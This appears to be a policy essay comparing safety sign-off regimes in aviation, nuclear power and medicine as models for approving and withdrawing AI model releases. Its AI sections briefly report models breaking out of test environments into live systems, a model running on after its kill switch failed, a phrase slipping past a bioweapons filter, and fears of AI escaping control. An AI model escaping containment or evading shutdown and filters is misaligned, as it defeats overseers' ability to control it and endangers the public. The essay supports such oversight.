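# Binding safety sign-off in aviation, nuclear power and medicine as a model for vetoes over AI launches

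## What a binding safety sign-off is and how three industries use it

In the United States, nobody may fly a newly built airliner until it has its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches its approved design and is safe to operate. A US company needs no such certificate to release an AI model and sets its own launch date. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most capable AI models, notes that under the law that year, all testing before release was voluntary and a firm could train a model of any size at whatever level of risk it chose to accept.

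The certificate is an example of a binding safety sign-off, a rule that keeps a product out of use until a particular person or authority has approved it as safe. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine all have such rules, and several people have proposed copying them for AI. *Certified Safe* calls the government version "approval regulation" and lists the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, among the public supporters of the idea. The general idea is fairly easy to support, but the three industries differ on who signs, what the signature covers and what happens until it is given.

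### Aviation, nuclear power and medicine

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approves an airliner in stages. The U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019) sets out the tests. A type certificate approves the design, once the regulator finds that it performs properly and meets the minimum standards. A production certificate allows the factory to build copies, and each copy then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions and exemption* makes it illegal to operate a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate. That ban doesn't mention delivery, but Airways, an aviation magazine, describes the certificate as a step that comes before an aircraft can reach its customer.

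The person who signs need not work for the government. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, can authorise a company to make safety findings on its behalf, which is called delegated certification. Boeing has an internal unit that does this. The FAA took away the unit's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems. In September 2025 it gave part of the power back, with Boeing and the FAA signing in alternating weeks. Eight months of data showed comparable production quality whichever of them signed, and the FAA restored the power for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

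Nuclear power has a longer procedure. The U.S. Code's *License required* generally makes it unlawful to possess or use a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a body of five commissioners with a technical staff. The NRC's 2020 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes two routes. On the older route, a company obtains a construction permit and later an operating licence, supporting each application with a safety analysis report on the design, the site and a range of hypothetical accidents. Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence, which authorises construction and lists in advance the inspections, tests and analyses that the finished plant must pass. The plant may operate only after the Commission verifies that it has passed them.

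Much of this procedure is now changing because an executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The agency affirmed a third, optional route in March 2026 (Campbell, 2026, in *Navigating Nuclear*). In July it proposed rewriting the two older routes, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes new hearing rules, with strict deadlines, for contested cases that the agency announces on or after 3 December 2026. A company still needs a licence, but these changes affect how quickly and by what route it gets one.

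In medicine, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each new drug, and the manufacturer usually approves each batch. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs*, no one may put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in effect. The applicant must submit full reports of the studies of the drug's safety and effectiveness, along with its composition and manufacturing methods. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires a manufacturer to have a quality control unit with authority to approve or reject its products. Under the same code's *Testing and release for distribution*, the manufacturer must test each batch before release and reject any that fails, though it may reprocess the material and try again. For some biological products, a category that includes vaccines, the FDA can require that it release each lot itself. Once it has notified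 the manufacturer of this requirement, no lot may leave until the FDA releases it, as the agency's *Lot Release* explains.

| Industry | Thing approved | Signer | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The design | Aviation regulator (FAA) | Production and every later certificate depend on it |
| Aviation | Each aircraft | Aviation regulator, or a company unit acting for it | Nobody may operate the aircraft without it |
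| Nuclear power | Each plant | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nobody may possess or use the reactor without it |
| Medicine | The drug | Drug regulator (FDA) | The drug may not enter interstate commerce without it |
| Medicine | Each batch | The maker's quality control unit; for some biological products also the drug regulator | A batch that fails must not go out |

### Four powers that people confuse

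People use the word "oversight" for safety bodies with very different powers. We can compare these bodies by whether they can advise, audit, delay or refuse.

An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, for example, is an independent expert group that reviews applications to build or operate a US nuclear plant. It meets the applicant and the staff, then sends a report to the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), who decide. The NRC narrowed the committee's role in November 2026, according to a one-line mention in The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). If that is right, the change did not remove a veto, because the committee never had the power to stop a reactor.

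Auditors can read the records, walk the factory floor and report what they find, but they cannot block a product themselves. Someone with that power has to act on their findings. In aviation one agency has both powers, so when it disliked what it saw in its inspections of Boeing, it could stop Boeing from signing off on aircraft. A drug maker's quality control unit also has both, since it may review the production records and then reject the batch.

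A power to refuse approval can turn into a power only to delay if it has a deadline. For example, the US drug law of 1938 required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but *Certified Safe* notes that the drug regulator had only 60 days to deny an application. After that the drug could go on sale, even if officials still had doubts.

A refusal to sign off has no end date. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX-7, a smaller version of the MAX, for almost a decade. Before approving the design in August 2026, it required updates to the flight-control software and the crew alerting system, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system (FAA, 2026). An adviser could have recommended these changes and an auditor could have found the need for them, but Boeing had to make them because it could not otherwise get the certificate.

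### The vocabulary of a sign-off

Someone with release authority must approve a product before it may go into use. All the signers in the table have this authority. A launch veto is the power to stop or delay an AI release that others in the company want, through an objection they cannot simply set aside. The two powers have almost the same effect when the holder objects, but they differ when the holder is ill, has resigned or never hears about the launch. In those cases, a product that needs release approval cannot ship, while one subject only to a veto can, because nobody has objected.

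The default is what happens when nobody decides in time. Current US drug law gives the regulator 180 days to approve an application or offer the applicant a hearing, unless both agree to more time. The U.S. Code forbids sale without an approval in effect, so the drug stays off the market if the regulator misses the deadline. Under the 1938 law, a missed deadline allowed the drug to be sold. Two rules that each give a regulator a fixed period to object can therefore protect the public to very different degrees.

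In drug approval, the burden of proof is on the company to show that its drug is safe, not on the regulator to show that it is dangerous. An AI company could easily do the reverse. If its safety team must demonstrate that a model is dangerous to hold the launch, then limited evidence, a rushed test or an ambiguous result all count in favour of release.

Acceptance criteria are conditions that someone writes down before the evidence is in, and that the evidence must meet for approval. A signature means little if the criteria are poor. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill had a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat, which its control laboratory cleared after testing the flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Modern rules for drug batches are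 tighter, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires sampling criteria adequate to show that a batch meets its specifications, including stated levels at which the firm accepts or rejects it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are common in the nuclear and aviation industries, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch one for an AI model in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. A case needs an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope within which the argument holds. In their sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence is test results and reports from outside experts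 who tried to break the system. The scope covers access through a free online account and allows for about a year of expected improvements, after which the developer has to write a new case.

Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be good enough for a real model, and they acknowledge the method's weak points. Critics say that safety cases create false confidence, because a sound one is very hard to write and hard to review, and there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do. A safety case is a document and has no power to stop anything. The developer writes it, someone else ought to review it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. Buhl and colleagues do put the burden of proof on the developer, since the reader is supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

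An override is a decision by a higher authority to release, or to hold, against the signer's judgement. If the nuclear commissioners license a plant that their advisory committee advises against, that is not an override, because the committee gives advice and does not sign off. Drug law gives limited protection against a related problem, interference from colleagues elsewhere in the agency. The written decisions of the division that reviews a drug bind field and compliance staff, who can get a decision changed only by showing the division why it should change.

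### What it means to release an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train one by running an enormous amount of data through a computing system that gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Only a few developers can afford this. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models in 2024 at over $100 million, and forecast a billion-dollar training run by 2027. After this training, the developer refines the model with further training and adds safeguards, such as monitoring for misuse.

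Buhl and colleagues use "deployment" for any step that gives a model to certain users or applies it to real tasks, and it comes in many degrees. The earliest is usually internal deployment, in which the company's own staff and systems use the model, perhaps for months, before anyone outside sees it. The public gets access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can restrict or cut off this access if something goes wrong. It can also publish the model's weights, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the model, but it cannot recall those copies.

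An airliner has one obvious point for sign-off, when it leaves the factory, but an AI model has several, so it matters which activities the law covers. Drug law applies to commerce. A similar rule for AI would cover a public launch but not a model that a company uses only on its own premises, however capable. Nuclear law applies to possession and use, so a similar rule would cover a model from the day it existed. Aviation law falls in between, because it bans operating an aircraft without sign-off, whoever owns it.

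*Certified Safe* borrows mainly from aviation, but requires the first approval earlier, before the product exists. A developer would need the regulator's permission to train any model using more than a set amount of computation. To get it, the developer would describe the model, estimate how capable it would become and agree to safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The regulator would issue a deployment card, setting out the conditions of lawful use, only if the finished model met every requirement. The proposal names unsanctioned deployment, including deployment inside the company, as one of the main obstacles. A company could run an uncertified model on its own servers and an outside inspector might see no sign of it, whereas an uncertified airliner would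 have to take off from an airport in public view.

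## Deciding what a signature covers and when it lapses

The FAA's approval of an airliner's design covers only the design and does not allow anyone to fly a particular aircraft. Whoever sets up a sign-off has to decide what it covers, how much that can change before someone must sign again, and what ends the approval. These choices matter a lot for AI, because a developer can keep changing a model after its release, sometimes without users noticing.

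### What each industry approves

Aviation regulators approve the design, the factory and each aircraft separately because each can go wrong on its own. A design flaw affects every aircraft built to that design, a badly run factory can build defective aircraft from a good design, and even a good factory can turn out one aircraft with a part missing. Separate certificates also let the regulator deal with one problem without reopening the rest. In 2022, for example, the FAA stopped Boeing from signing off on individual 787s but left the design approval in place.

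Nuclear regulators divide their approvals by stage, and even after a plant has its operating licence, the NRC must approve some of the changes the operator wants to make. The danger is very different at each stage, since a half-built plant with no fuel cannot release radiation. When construction and operation are licensed separately, a company can spend years building a plant before it learns whether it may run it. The combined licence reduces that risk by listing the final tests before construction starts.

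In medicine, a drug needs further approval before it reaches more people. Before a company tries a new drug on people in the United States, it sends the FDA its laboratory and animal data and its trial plan. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA puts it on hold. Marketing approval comes later, based on the trial results, and covers the drug for the uses on its label. Doctors may still prescribe it for other uses, so the approval restricts what the company may promote more tightly than what patients take. Each batch also needs its own release, because a safe drug can still be contaminated during manufacturing.

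An AI model hardly needs a factory certificate or a batch release, because a computer can copy a file of weights exactly and check the copy. But the service built around the weights can vary. One company might run a model behind filters that block dangerous requests, while another lets the same model run code with nobody watching. Signing off on the weights alone would treat those two services as equally safe. It makes more sense to approve a combination of weights, safeguards, tools and users. Buhl and colleagues do roughly this when they limit their sample safety case to access through a free online account.

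### Rules for changing an approved product

Under FAA regulations, aircraft makers must classify each design change as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and every other change is major. The maker can approve minor changes by a method the FAA has accepted, without sending in the data first. For a major change, the maker must show that the altered design meets the safety standards, and the FAA then amends the type certificate. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, the maker must apply for a new certificate.

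Safety standards tighten over the decades, and an altered aircraft generally has to meet the current ones. Older standards can still apply to parts that the change does not affect, or where meeting the new ones would be impractical or add little safety. These exceptions allowed Boeing to certify the 737 MAX by amending a type certificate from 1967.

The NRC has a more explicit test for reactors, known in the industry as "50.59" after its section number. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* has the full text as of July 2026. An operator starts from the safety analysis report behind its licence, and must keep that report up to date. It first checks whether a proposed change would alter the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence. If so, it needs a licence amendment from the NRC.

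If not, the operator compares the change with eight criteria, and it needs an amendment if the change meets any of them:

- Four criteria cover more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, in the likelihood of a malfunction in important safety equipment, or in the consequences of either.
- Two cover new possibilities, namely an accident of a different type from any in the report, or a malfunction with a different result.
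- One covers changes that would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material.
- One covers departures from the method of evaluation that the operator used to show that the plant was safe.

Without the last criterion, an operator could avoid a worrying result by switching to a more favourable calculation. Under it, the operator may change its method only if the results are essentially the same or more cautious, or if the NRC has approved the new method for that purpose.

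When a change meets none of the criteria, the operator can make it without asking the NRC. It must write down its reasons, keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The NRC may therefore learn about a change two years after the operator made it.

The test depends heavily on the word "minimal". The older version made no allowance for minimal increases. According to NRC (1999), operators needed prior approval for any change involving an "unreviewed safety question", and the staff proposed dropping that term and allowing such increases. They suggested counting an increase in the consequences of an accident as minimal if it used up no more than 10 percent of the gap between the plant's calculated value and the regulatory guideline. The staff and the industry agreed on the 10 percent, but the NRC's advisory committee objected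 that nobody had properly justified it. The committee also wanted a fuller discussion of how to manage incremental changes.

We can see why with some invented numbers. Suppose the guideline for a radiation dose is 25 units and the plant's calculated dose is 5. The operator may add a tenth of the gap, or 2 units, without approval, which brings the dose to 7. The gap is now 18, so the next change may add 1.8. After ten such changes the dose is about 18 units, more than three times where it started, and the NRC has not approved any of them. The staff's proposal did include a separate ceiling for each type of accident, which could stop the climb earlier. But under the rule as it stands, the safety report includes the operator's earlier changes, so each new evaluation starts from the plant as last modified, not as the NRC originally licensed it.

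Since 11 June 2026, the NRC has accepted a method from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, as an alternative to the eight criteria, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried approving changes to medical devices before anyone makes them. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is guidance for devices that contain AI software, such as a program that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. The manufacturer submits a plan along with the device. Vecchione, writing about an earlier version of the guidance in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, explains that the plan sets out the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in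 *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, point out that once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each. Some modifications still need a new application.

Suppose the maker of the stroke program expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan might allow retraining on images from those scanners, name the test images, and set the minimum share of strokes an updated version must detect and the maximum rate of false alarms. The maker could release an update that passed but would have to keep the old version if the update failed. To make the program find tumours as well, the maker would have to go back to the FDA, because that is a new use.

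The reactor test can handle a change that nobody foresaw, but the operator judges its own change against a vague standard. A device plan leaves much less to judge because it sets the pass marks in advance, but it only works for changes that the maker can predict. It also works best for a product with one job, such as a stroke detector, which has an obvious measure of success that a general-purpose AI model lacks.

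### How an approval ends

An approval can end because someone decides to end it, or because a condition attached to it no longer holds.

An approved airliner can keep flying until a regulator decides to ground it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that the fault could cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if left uncorrected. A second MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346. The next day the FAA said it did not yet have the data to act. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after 51 other regulators had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

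The FAA acted much faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day it grounded about 171 aircraft with a similar panel, and the grounding lasted 20 days. The narrower order was possible because the fault was visible and the FAA knew which aircraft shared it. In 2019, the FAA waited for evidence that the two crashes were related. Regulators tend to let an approved aircraft keep flying until they have evidence of a problem, even though they would not have approved it without evidence that it was safe.

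Drug law has the same structure. The FDA can withdraw an approval if new evidence shows that a drug is unsafe, but it must first notify the company and offer it a hearing. If the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the US health secretary can suspend the approval at once and the hearing comes afterwards. Joseph Califano, then the secretary, did this in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

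A reactor can lose its permission to run without any new decision by the regulator. The technical specifications in its licence list the equipment that must be working for safe operation. If something on the list fails, the operator must follow the remedy in the specifications or shut the reactor down. At many plants, for example, an operator that loses one of its two emergency diesel generators must get it working again within 72 hours or begin a shutdown. The specifications also require regular tests of the safety equipment, so that the operator can find failures before the equipment is needed. If the reactor exceeds one of its safety limits, which protect the barriers around the fuel, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees.

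These limits avoid much of the delay the FAA had in 2019, because the argument about what counts as too dangerous took place before the licence was issued. The operator knows in advance what to do, and the NRC does not have to prove that an accident is likely. An AI approval could include similar limits. For instance, a developer might have to suspend a service if its misuse monitoring stopped working, and could restart it once the monitoring was restored.

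The developer would also have to test its means of stopping the model. On 20 September 2026, an automated kill switch failed and an AI model kept running for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The equivalent in a reactor would be an untested emergency shutdown system.

### Which changes to an AI model need a new signature

Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that in November 2026 a committee of the UK's House of Commons recommended reassessing a high-risk system after material changes in its capabilities, safeguards or use. The list is sensible, but "material" has the same problem as "minimal". The rules for reactors, aircraft and devices suggest a more specific way to sort the changes.

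| Change | New signature? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Yes, except for small updates under a plan agreed in advance | The model may be able to cause harms that nobody tested for |
| Stronger safeguards | No, but the developer keeps a record and tests them | Waiting for approval leaves a known weakness open |
| Weaker safeguards | Yes | The approval may have depended on them |
| New tools | Yes, if they allow new kinds of action | The same weights can now do more damage |
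| Longer autonomy | Yes, beyond the approved limit | People have fewer chances to catch a mistake |
| Internal use | Yes, with a narrower approval | Harm can occur before any public release |
| Open weights | Always | Nobody can withdraw them afterwards |

New weights are the hardest change to classify. An engineer can often calculate what a new valve will do to a reactor, but nobody can read a model's abilities from its weights, so the developer has to run tests to find out whether the new version creates a danger of a different type. New weights should therefore normally require a new signature. As an exception, modeled on a device plan, the developer could make small adjustments, such as correcting a model's mistakes in one language, if the new version passes a fixed set of safety tests.

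Developers would have an incentive to call large updates small, and a long series of truly small ones could add up to a very different model. The developer should therefore compare each update with the version the signer last approved, not with last month's version. The developer should also need approval to change the tests, for the same reason that a reactor operator needs approval to change its calculations.

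Changes to safeguards are different because making them quickly can make people safer. If a developer discovers a phrase that gets past its filter for questions about biological weapons, it should block the phrase that day. But a change that looks like an improvement can have side effects. For example, a new filter might slow down the monitoring system. So the developer should write down why it thinks the change is safe, as reactor operators do, and someone else should read those records far more often than every two years. Removing the filter, or switching it off for some customers, still needs a signature.

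New tools and longer periods of autonomy change what a model can do even when its weights stay the same. A calculator adds little risk. Access to a company's email or the ability to run code on outside computers could invalidate an old safety argument, especially one that assumed the model could only produce text. The test should be whether the tool allows a kind of harm the signer did not consider.

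An approval could set a maximum time that a model may work between human checks, much like an operating limit, and the developer would need a new signature to raise it. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance, in each hour that it works alone, of doing something seriously unauthorised. The chance is 0.1 percent for a one-hour task and about 9.5 percent for a 100-hour task. A customer who runs a hundred separate one-hour tasks faces the same total risk, but someone can look at the results after each task and stop.

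Internal use needs a signature because a model can do damage while only its developer has it. Fladgate reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September 2026 that models had broken out of test environments, in some cases reaching live systems. But a developer has to run a model to test it. Aviation handles the same problem by giving prototypes experimental certificates, which allow restricted test flights but not passenger service. Human drug trials work similarly. A developer could get a narrow approval to test a model in a closed environment, and then need a broader one before its staff use the model for everyday work.

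*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, under which government evaluators would test models before either internal or external deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has urged Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train future ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He is concerned that AI could start to improve itself and escape human control. Under a sign-off system, training future models would be an internal use with its own conditions, since a model that is safe for drafting emails may not be safe for building its successor.

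### Withdrawing a model that someone else runs

All of this assumes that someone can enforce the end of an approval. On 13 October 2026 the Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports how the first two said they would respond if the UK's intelligence agencies or its AI Security Institute, which tests models, warned them that a model was dangerous. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company would check the warning immediately and, if it controlled the model, could pause deployment or training, or decide not to release it. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if any of the agencies gave it convincing evidence.

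Both men added that their power to switch off a model depends on who provides it. Other companies can run the models on infrastructure that the developer does not fully control, and Duff Gordon acknowledged that OpenAI does not always control a model run this way.

These were promises, and the companies themselves would decide whether the evidence was convincing. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, said at the same hearing that the institute does not certify models and cannot stop a company from releasing one it considers dangerous.

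A developer can turn off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in 2026 when the US government forced it to switch off Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* says the shutdown cut off UK users without warning. If a cloud company runs the model for its own customers, that company has to act too. The developer can require this by contract, because it knows who the cloud company is. A signer could refuse approval until every host had agreed to switch the model off within a fixed number of hours and had shown that it could.

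Open weights are much harder to recall, because the copies run on computers with no connection to the developer. There is no list of who has them, whereas the FAA could ground the MAX because it knew which airlines had it. Users can also train the model further to remove its safeguards, and even a perfect update from the developer would reach only the people who chose to install it. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, similarly describes such models as easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. It also notes that firms based in the United States and China, outside the UK's reach, develop most of the leading models.

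After a dangerous release, a government could still order websites to remove the model file and cloud companies to stop running the model, which would make it harder to get. Khawam argues that export controls can also work if governments apply them at the right points. But none of these measures would retrieve a copy from someone who already had one and wanted to use it for harm.

A signer who approves open weights therefore has to judge the model as other people might alter it, with its safeguards removed and tools added that do not exist yet. The approval can have an expiry date, as Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case does, but the model will keep working after that date.

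## Choosing who signs

An FDA official approves a new drug, a Boeing employee can make safety findings for the FAA, and under EU law a named professional must certify every batch of medicine. The official works for the regulator, while the other two usually work for the company whose product they judge. The official is more independent, but someone inside the company usually knows the product much better.

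### Officials who work for the regulator

The president nominates the NRC's five commissioners, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The commissioners decide the most important licensing questions, and senior staff sign licences under their authority. At the FDA, the director of the office or division that reviewed a drug normally signs its approval letter. The law doesn't require the director to hold a particular degree, but a team that usually includes doctors, chemists, toxicologists and statisticians reviews the application first.

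An official who isn't satisfied can refuse to sign. The company must then produce better evidence, appeal within the agency or go to court. It can't fire the official, though politicians sometimes do. The law lets a president remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving any of those reasons.

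US law generally shields federal employees from personal lawsuits over their work, so anyone they harm has to sue the government, and those cases are hard to win. In 1973 a Boeing 707 caught fire near Paris and most of the people on board died. The airline, Varig, argued that US officials had certified the aircraft without checking that a lavatory waste bin could contain a fire. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that Varig could not sue, because the certifying agency was entitled to choose how much to check. Four years later the court let a family sue over a vaccine that they said had given their baby polio, because they claimed officials had skipped checks that government rules required. The government may therefore have to pay if its officials break a rule, but generally not if they chose a lax one.

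### Company employees who sign for the regulator

The US regulation *14 CFR Part 183* allows the FAA to appoint private people and organisations to examine aircraft and pilots on its behalf. Some designees are individuals, such as the doctors who check that pilots are fit to fly. A manufacturer can apply for an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a unit inside the company do this work.

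eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* has the full rule as of July 2026. The company tells the FAA which functions it wants to perform, shows that it has enough qualified people, and submits a procedures manual for approval. The unit's members, also known as authorized representatives, must have the experience and expertise for the findings they make, but the rule doesn't demand a particular degree or exam. The manual has to describe the knowledge that each position requires.

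Before ODAs, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers. ODAs let companies choose their own representatives, but Congress partly reversed that after the 737 MAX crashes. The U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* requires FAA approval for any representative an aircraft or engine designer has selected since 1 January 2022.

A representative can decline to find that a part meets the rules. The company then has to change the part, offer better evidence or take the question to the FAA. The FAA can also reserve some findings for itself, and the representatives may not issue a certificate until it has made them. It can later hand a reserved finding back to the representatives. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told Congress that the agency had first reserved MCAS, the flight-control system suspected in both MAX crashes, for itself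 and later released it to Boeing's unit, according to the aviation news service AIN (2019).

The company still decides a representative's pay and promotion, but it must give its representatives enough authority to do the job and keep them free of conflicting duties. A 2020 US reform law also made it unlawful to interfere with their work, including by putting undue pressure on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* requires the FAA to keep trying to minimise interference. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference with ODA Unit Members* (2022) gave its staff instructions on this and was also meant to let representatives speak freely to the agency.

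Most of the legal burden falls on the company. It must keep a sample of each representative's signature and the data behind each finding, and it must report within 48 hours any change that could affect its ability to meet the rule. The FAA may inspect the unit at any time and suspend or end the whole authorization for any reason. Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization* explains that the FAA can also narrow the authorization to suit the company's staffing and capabilities. A representative who knowingly signs a false statement risks prosecution, but the company is mainly responsible for honest mistakes.

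### Professionals with a duty of their own

The EU requires a drug manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person available at all times, a role the Council of the European Union (2026) sets out in the agreed text of a new medicines directive. The Qualified Person certifies in a register that each batch complies with the law and the drug's marketing authorisation, and inspectors can consult the register for at least five years. The duty to certify is personal and applies whatever the person's relationship with the company. The company may not sell a batch that the Qualified Person won't certify.

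To become a Qualified Person, who signs off batches of medicine, candidates generally need a university degree of at least four years in a listed subject, such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, and two years of experience at a licensed manufacturer. They don't have to test every batch themselves. *Revision of Annex 16*, a report on changes to the EU's batch-release guidance, discusses which tasks they must do in person and which they can hand to others. According to *Danish Authority updated Document on Requirements for a QP*, a company in Denmark may appoint a "delegated" Qualified Person to release batches, but the authorised Qualified Person is still responsible, makes spot checks and countersigns every release.

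A manufacturer can replace its Qualified Person, but if it does so unexpectedly it must tell the regulator immediately, so the regulator can ask whether the previous one refused to sign something. National authorities may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as they begin disciplinary proceedings, and under the new text the suspension applies at every manufacturer concerned. National law sets the other penalties, which can be criminal. The role does not guarantee independence, because a manufacturer who is an individual with the right qualifications can act as their own Qualified Person.

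The EU's reform of its medicines law keeps the Qualified Person's central task of certifying each batch. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026, according to its *EU:n lääkealaa koskevat uudet säännöt* (2026). Member states must still write the directive into national law, as Taylor Wessing's *The 2026 Pharma Package* (2026) points out, so manufacturers will work under the old rules for some time.

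The reform widens the list of degrees to include biotechnology and some kinds of engineering. It also calls for experience across manufacturing, supply chains and quality systems, whereas the old rules focused on laboratory testing. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, a commentary for drug manufacturers, says these changes "do not bring a real relief".

A bigger change affects medicines that companies make at small sites near the patient, such as personalised therapies. Ropes & Gray's *Unpacking the EU Pharma Package* (2026) notes that companies must first submit written confirmation that the Qualified Person has verified each site's manufacturing standards. The Qualified Person at the central site then supervises the other sites, audits them regularly and visits them in person. The company must provide resources in proportion to the number of sites. A Qualified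 Person with 30 sites will have to rely much more on other people's work than one who works in the same building as the laboratory.

Nuclear power has a similar figure, the senior reactor operator, who directs the licensed operators running a reactor. The plant's owner employs these people, but the NRC licenses each of them. A candidate must pass a medical examination, a written exam and an operating test that includes emergencies on a simulator. The licence covers a particular plant. Afterwards the operator must keep training and passing tests, and work a minimum number of shifts.

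A senior operator must be in the control room whenever the reactor is running. The senior operator on shift decides whether safety equipment counts as working, a decision that can start the 72-hour limit for repairing a failed diesel generator, and can order a shutdown without waiting for a manager. In an emergency, a senior operator may approve a departure from the licence conditions if public safety requires it. The NRC can fine operators or revoke their licences. In 1987 it found operators asleep on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, shut the plant down and later fined some of them personally. The weak point of relying on operators is that they also lose their licence when they leave their employer.

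| Signer | Who chooses them | What they can refuse | Who can remove them | Personal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's official | The government | The licence or approval | The agency, or the president for commissioners | Small |
| Authorized representative | The company, now with FAA approval at design firms | A finding that the product meets the rules | The company; the FAA can end the whole unit's authority | Mainly for deliberate falsehood |
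| Qualified Person | The manufacturer, from people who meet the legal conditions | Certification of a batch | The manufacturer, or a national authority by suspension | Discipline and national penalties |
| Senior reactor operator | The plant's owner, subject to an NRC licence | Continued operation | The owner or the NRC | Fines, loss of licence |

### Why the FAA delegates

The usual argument for delegation is that the FAA could never hire enough people to do the work itself. According to AIN, Elwell told Congress that without ODAs the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Its entire safety organisation had about 7,000 people at the time. In 2019 about 1,500 Boeing employees made findings on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including roughly two dozen engineers, or one engineer for every 60 or so of the Boeing employees.

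Manufacturers do more than 90 percent of the certification work on new aircraft and parts, according to AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*, which cites the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog. Much of that work is routine, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds, but it doesn't show who made the difficult judgements.

Knowledge of the aircraft matters as well as the number of engineers. Boeing's engineers have spent years on the aircraft and know which calculations left little margin. An FAA engineer usually starts from the documents Boeing submits and may be covering several other projects.

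Unions representing FAA staff rejected the staffing argument in *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”* (2019). They had been told that the FAA wanted more delegation partly because it lacked resources and partly because industry disliked having it in the "critical path", the chain of tasks that determines when a project finishes. They replied that the claims about resources were inaccurate and that taking FAA engineers out of that path could harm safety. The unions had jobs to protect, but their objection about resources had merit, because they wanted the FAA only to keep its existing involvement, which would not have taken 10,000 new people.

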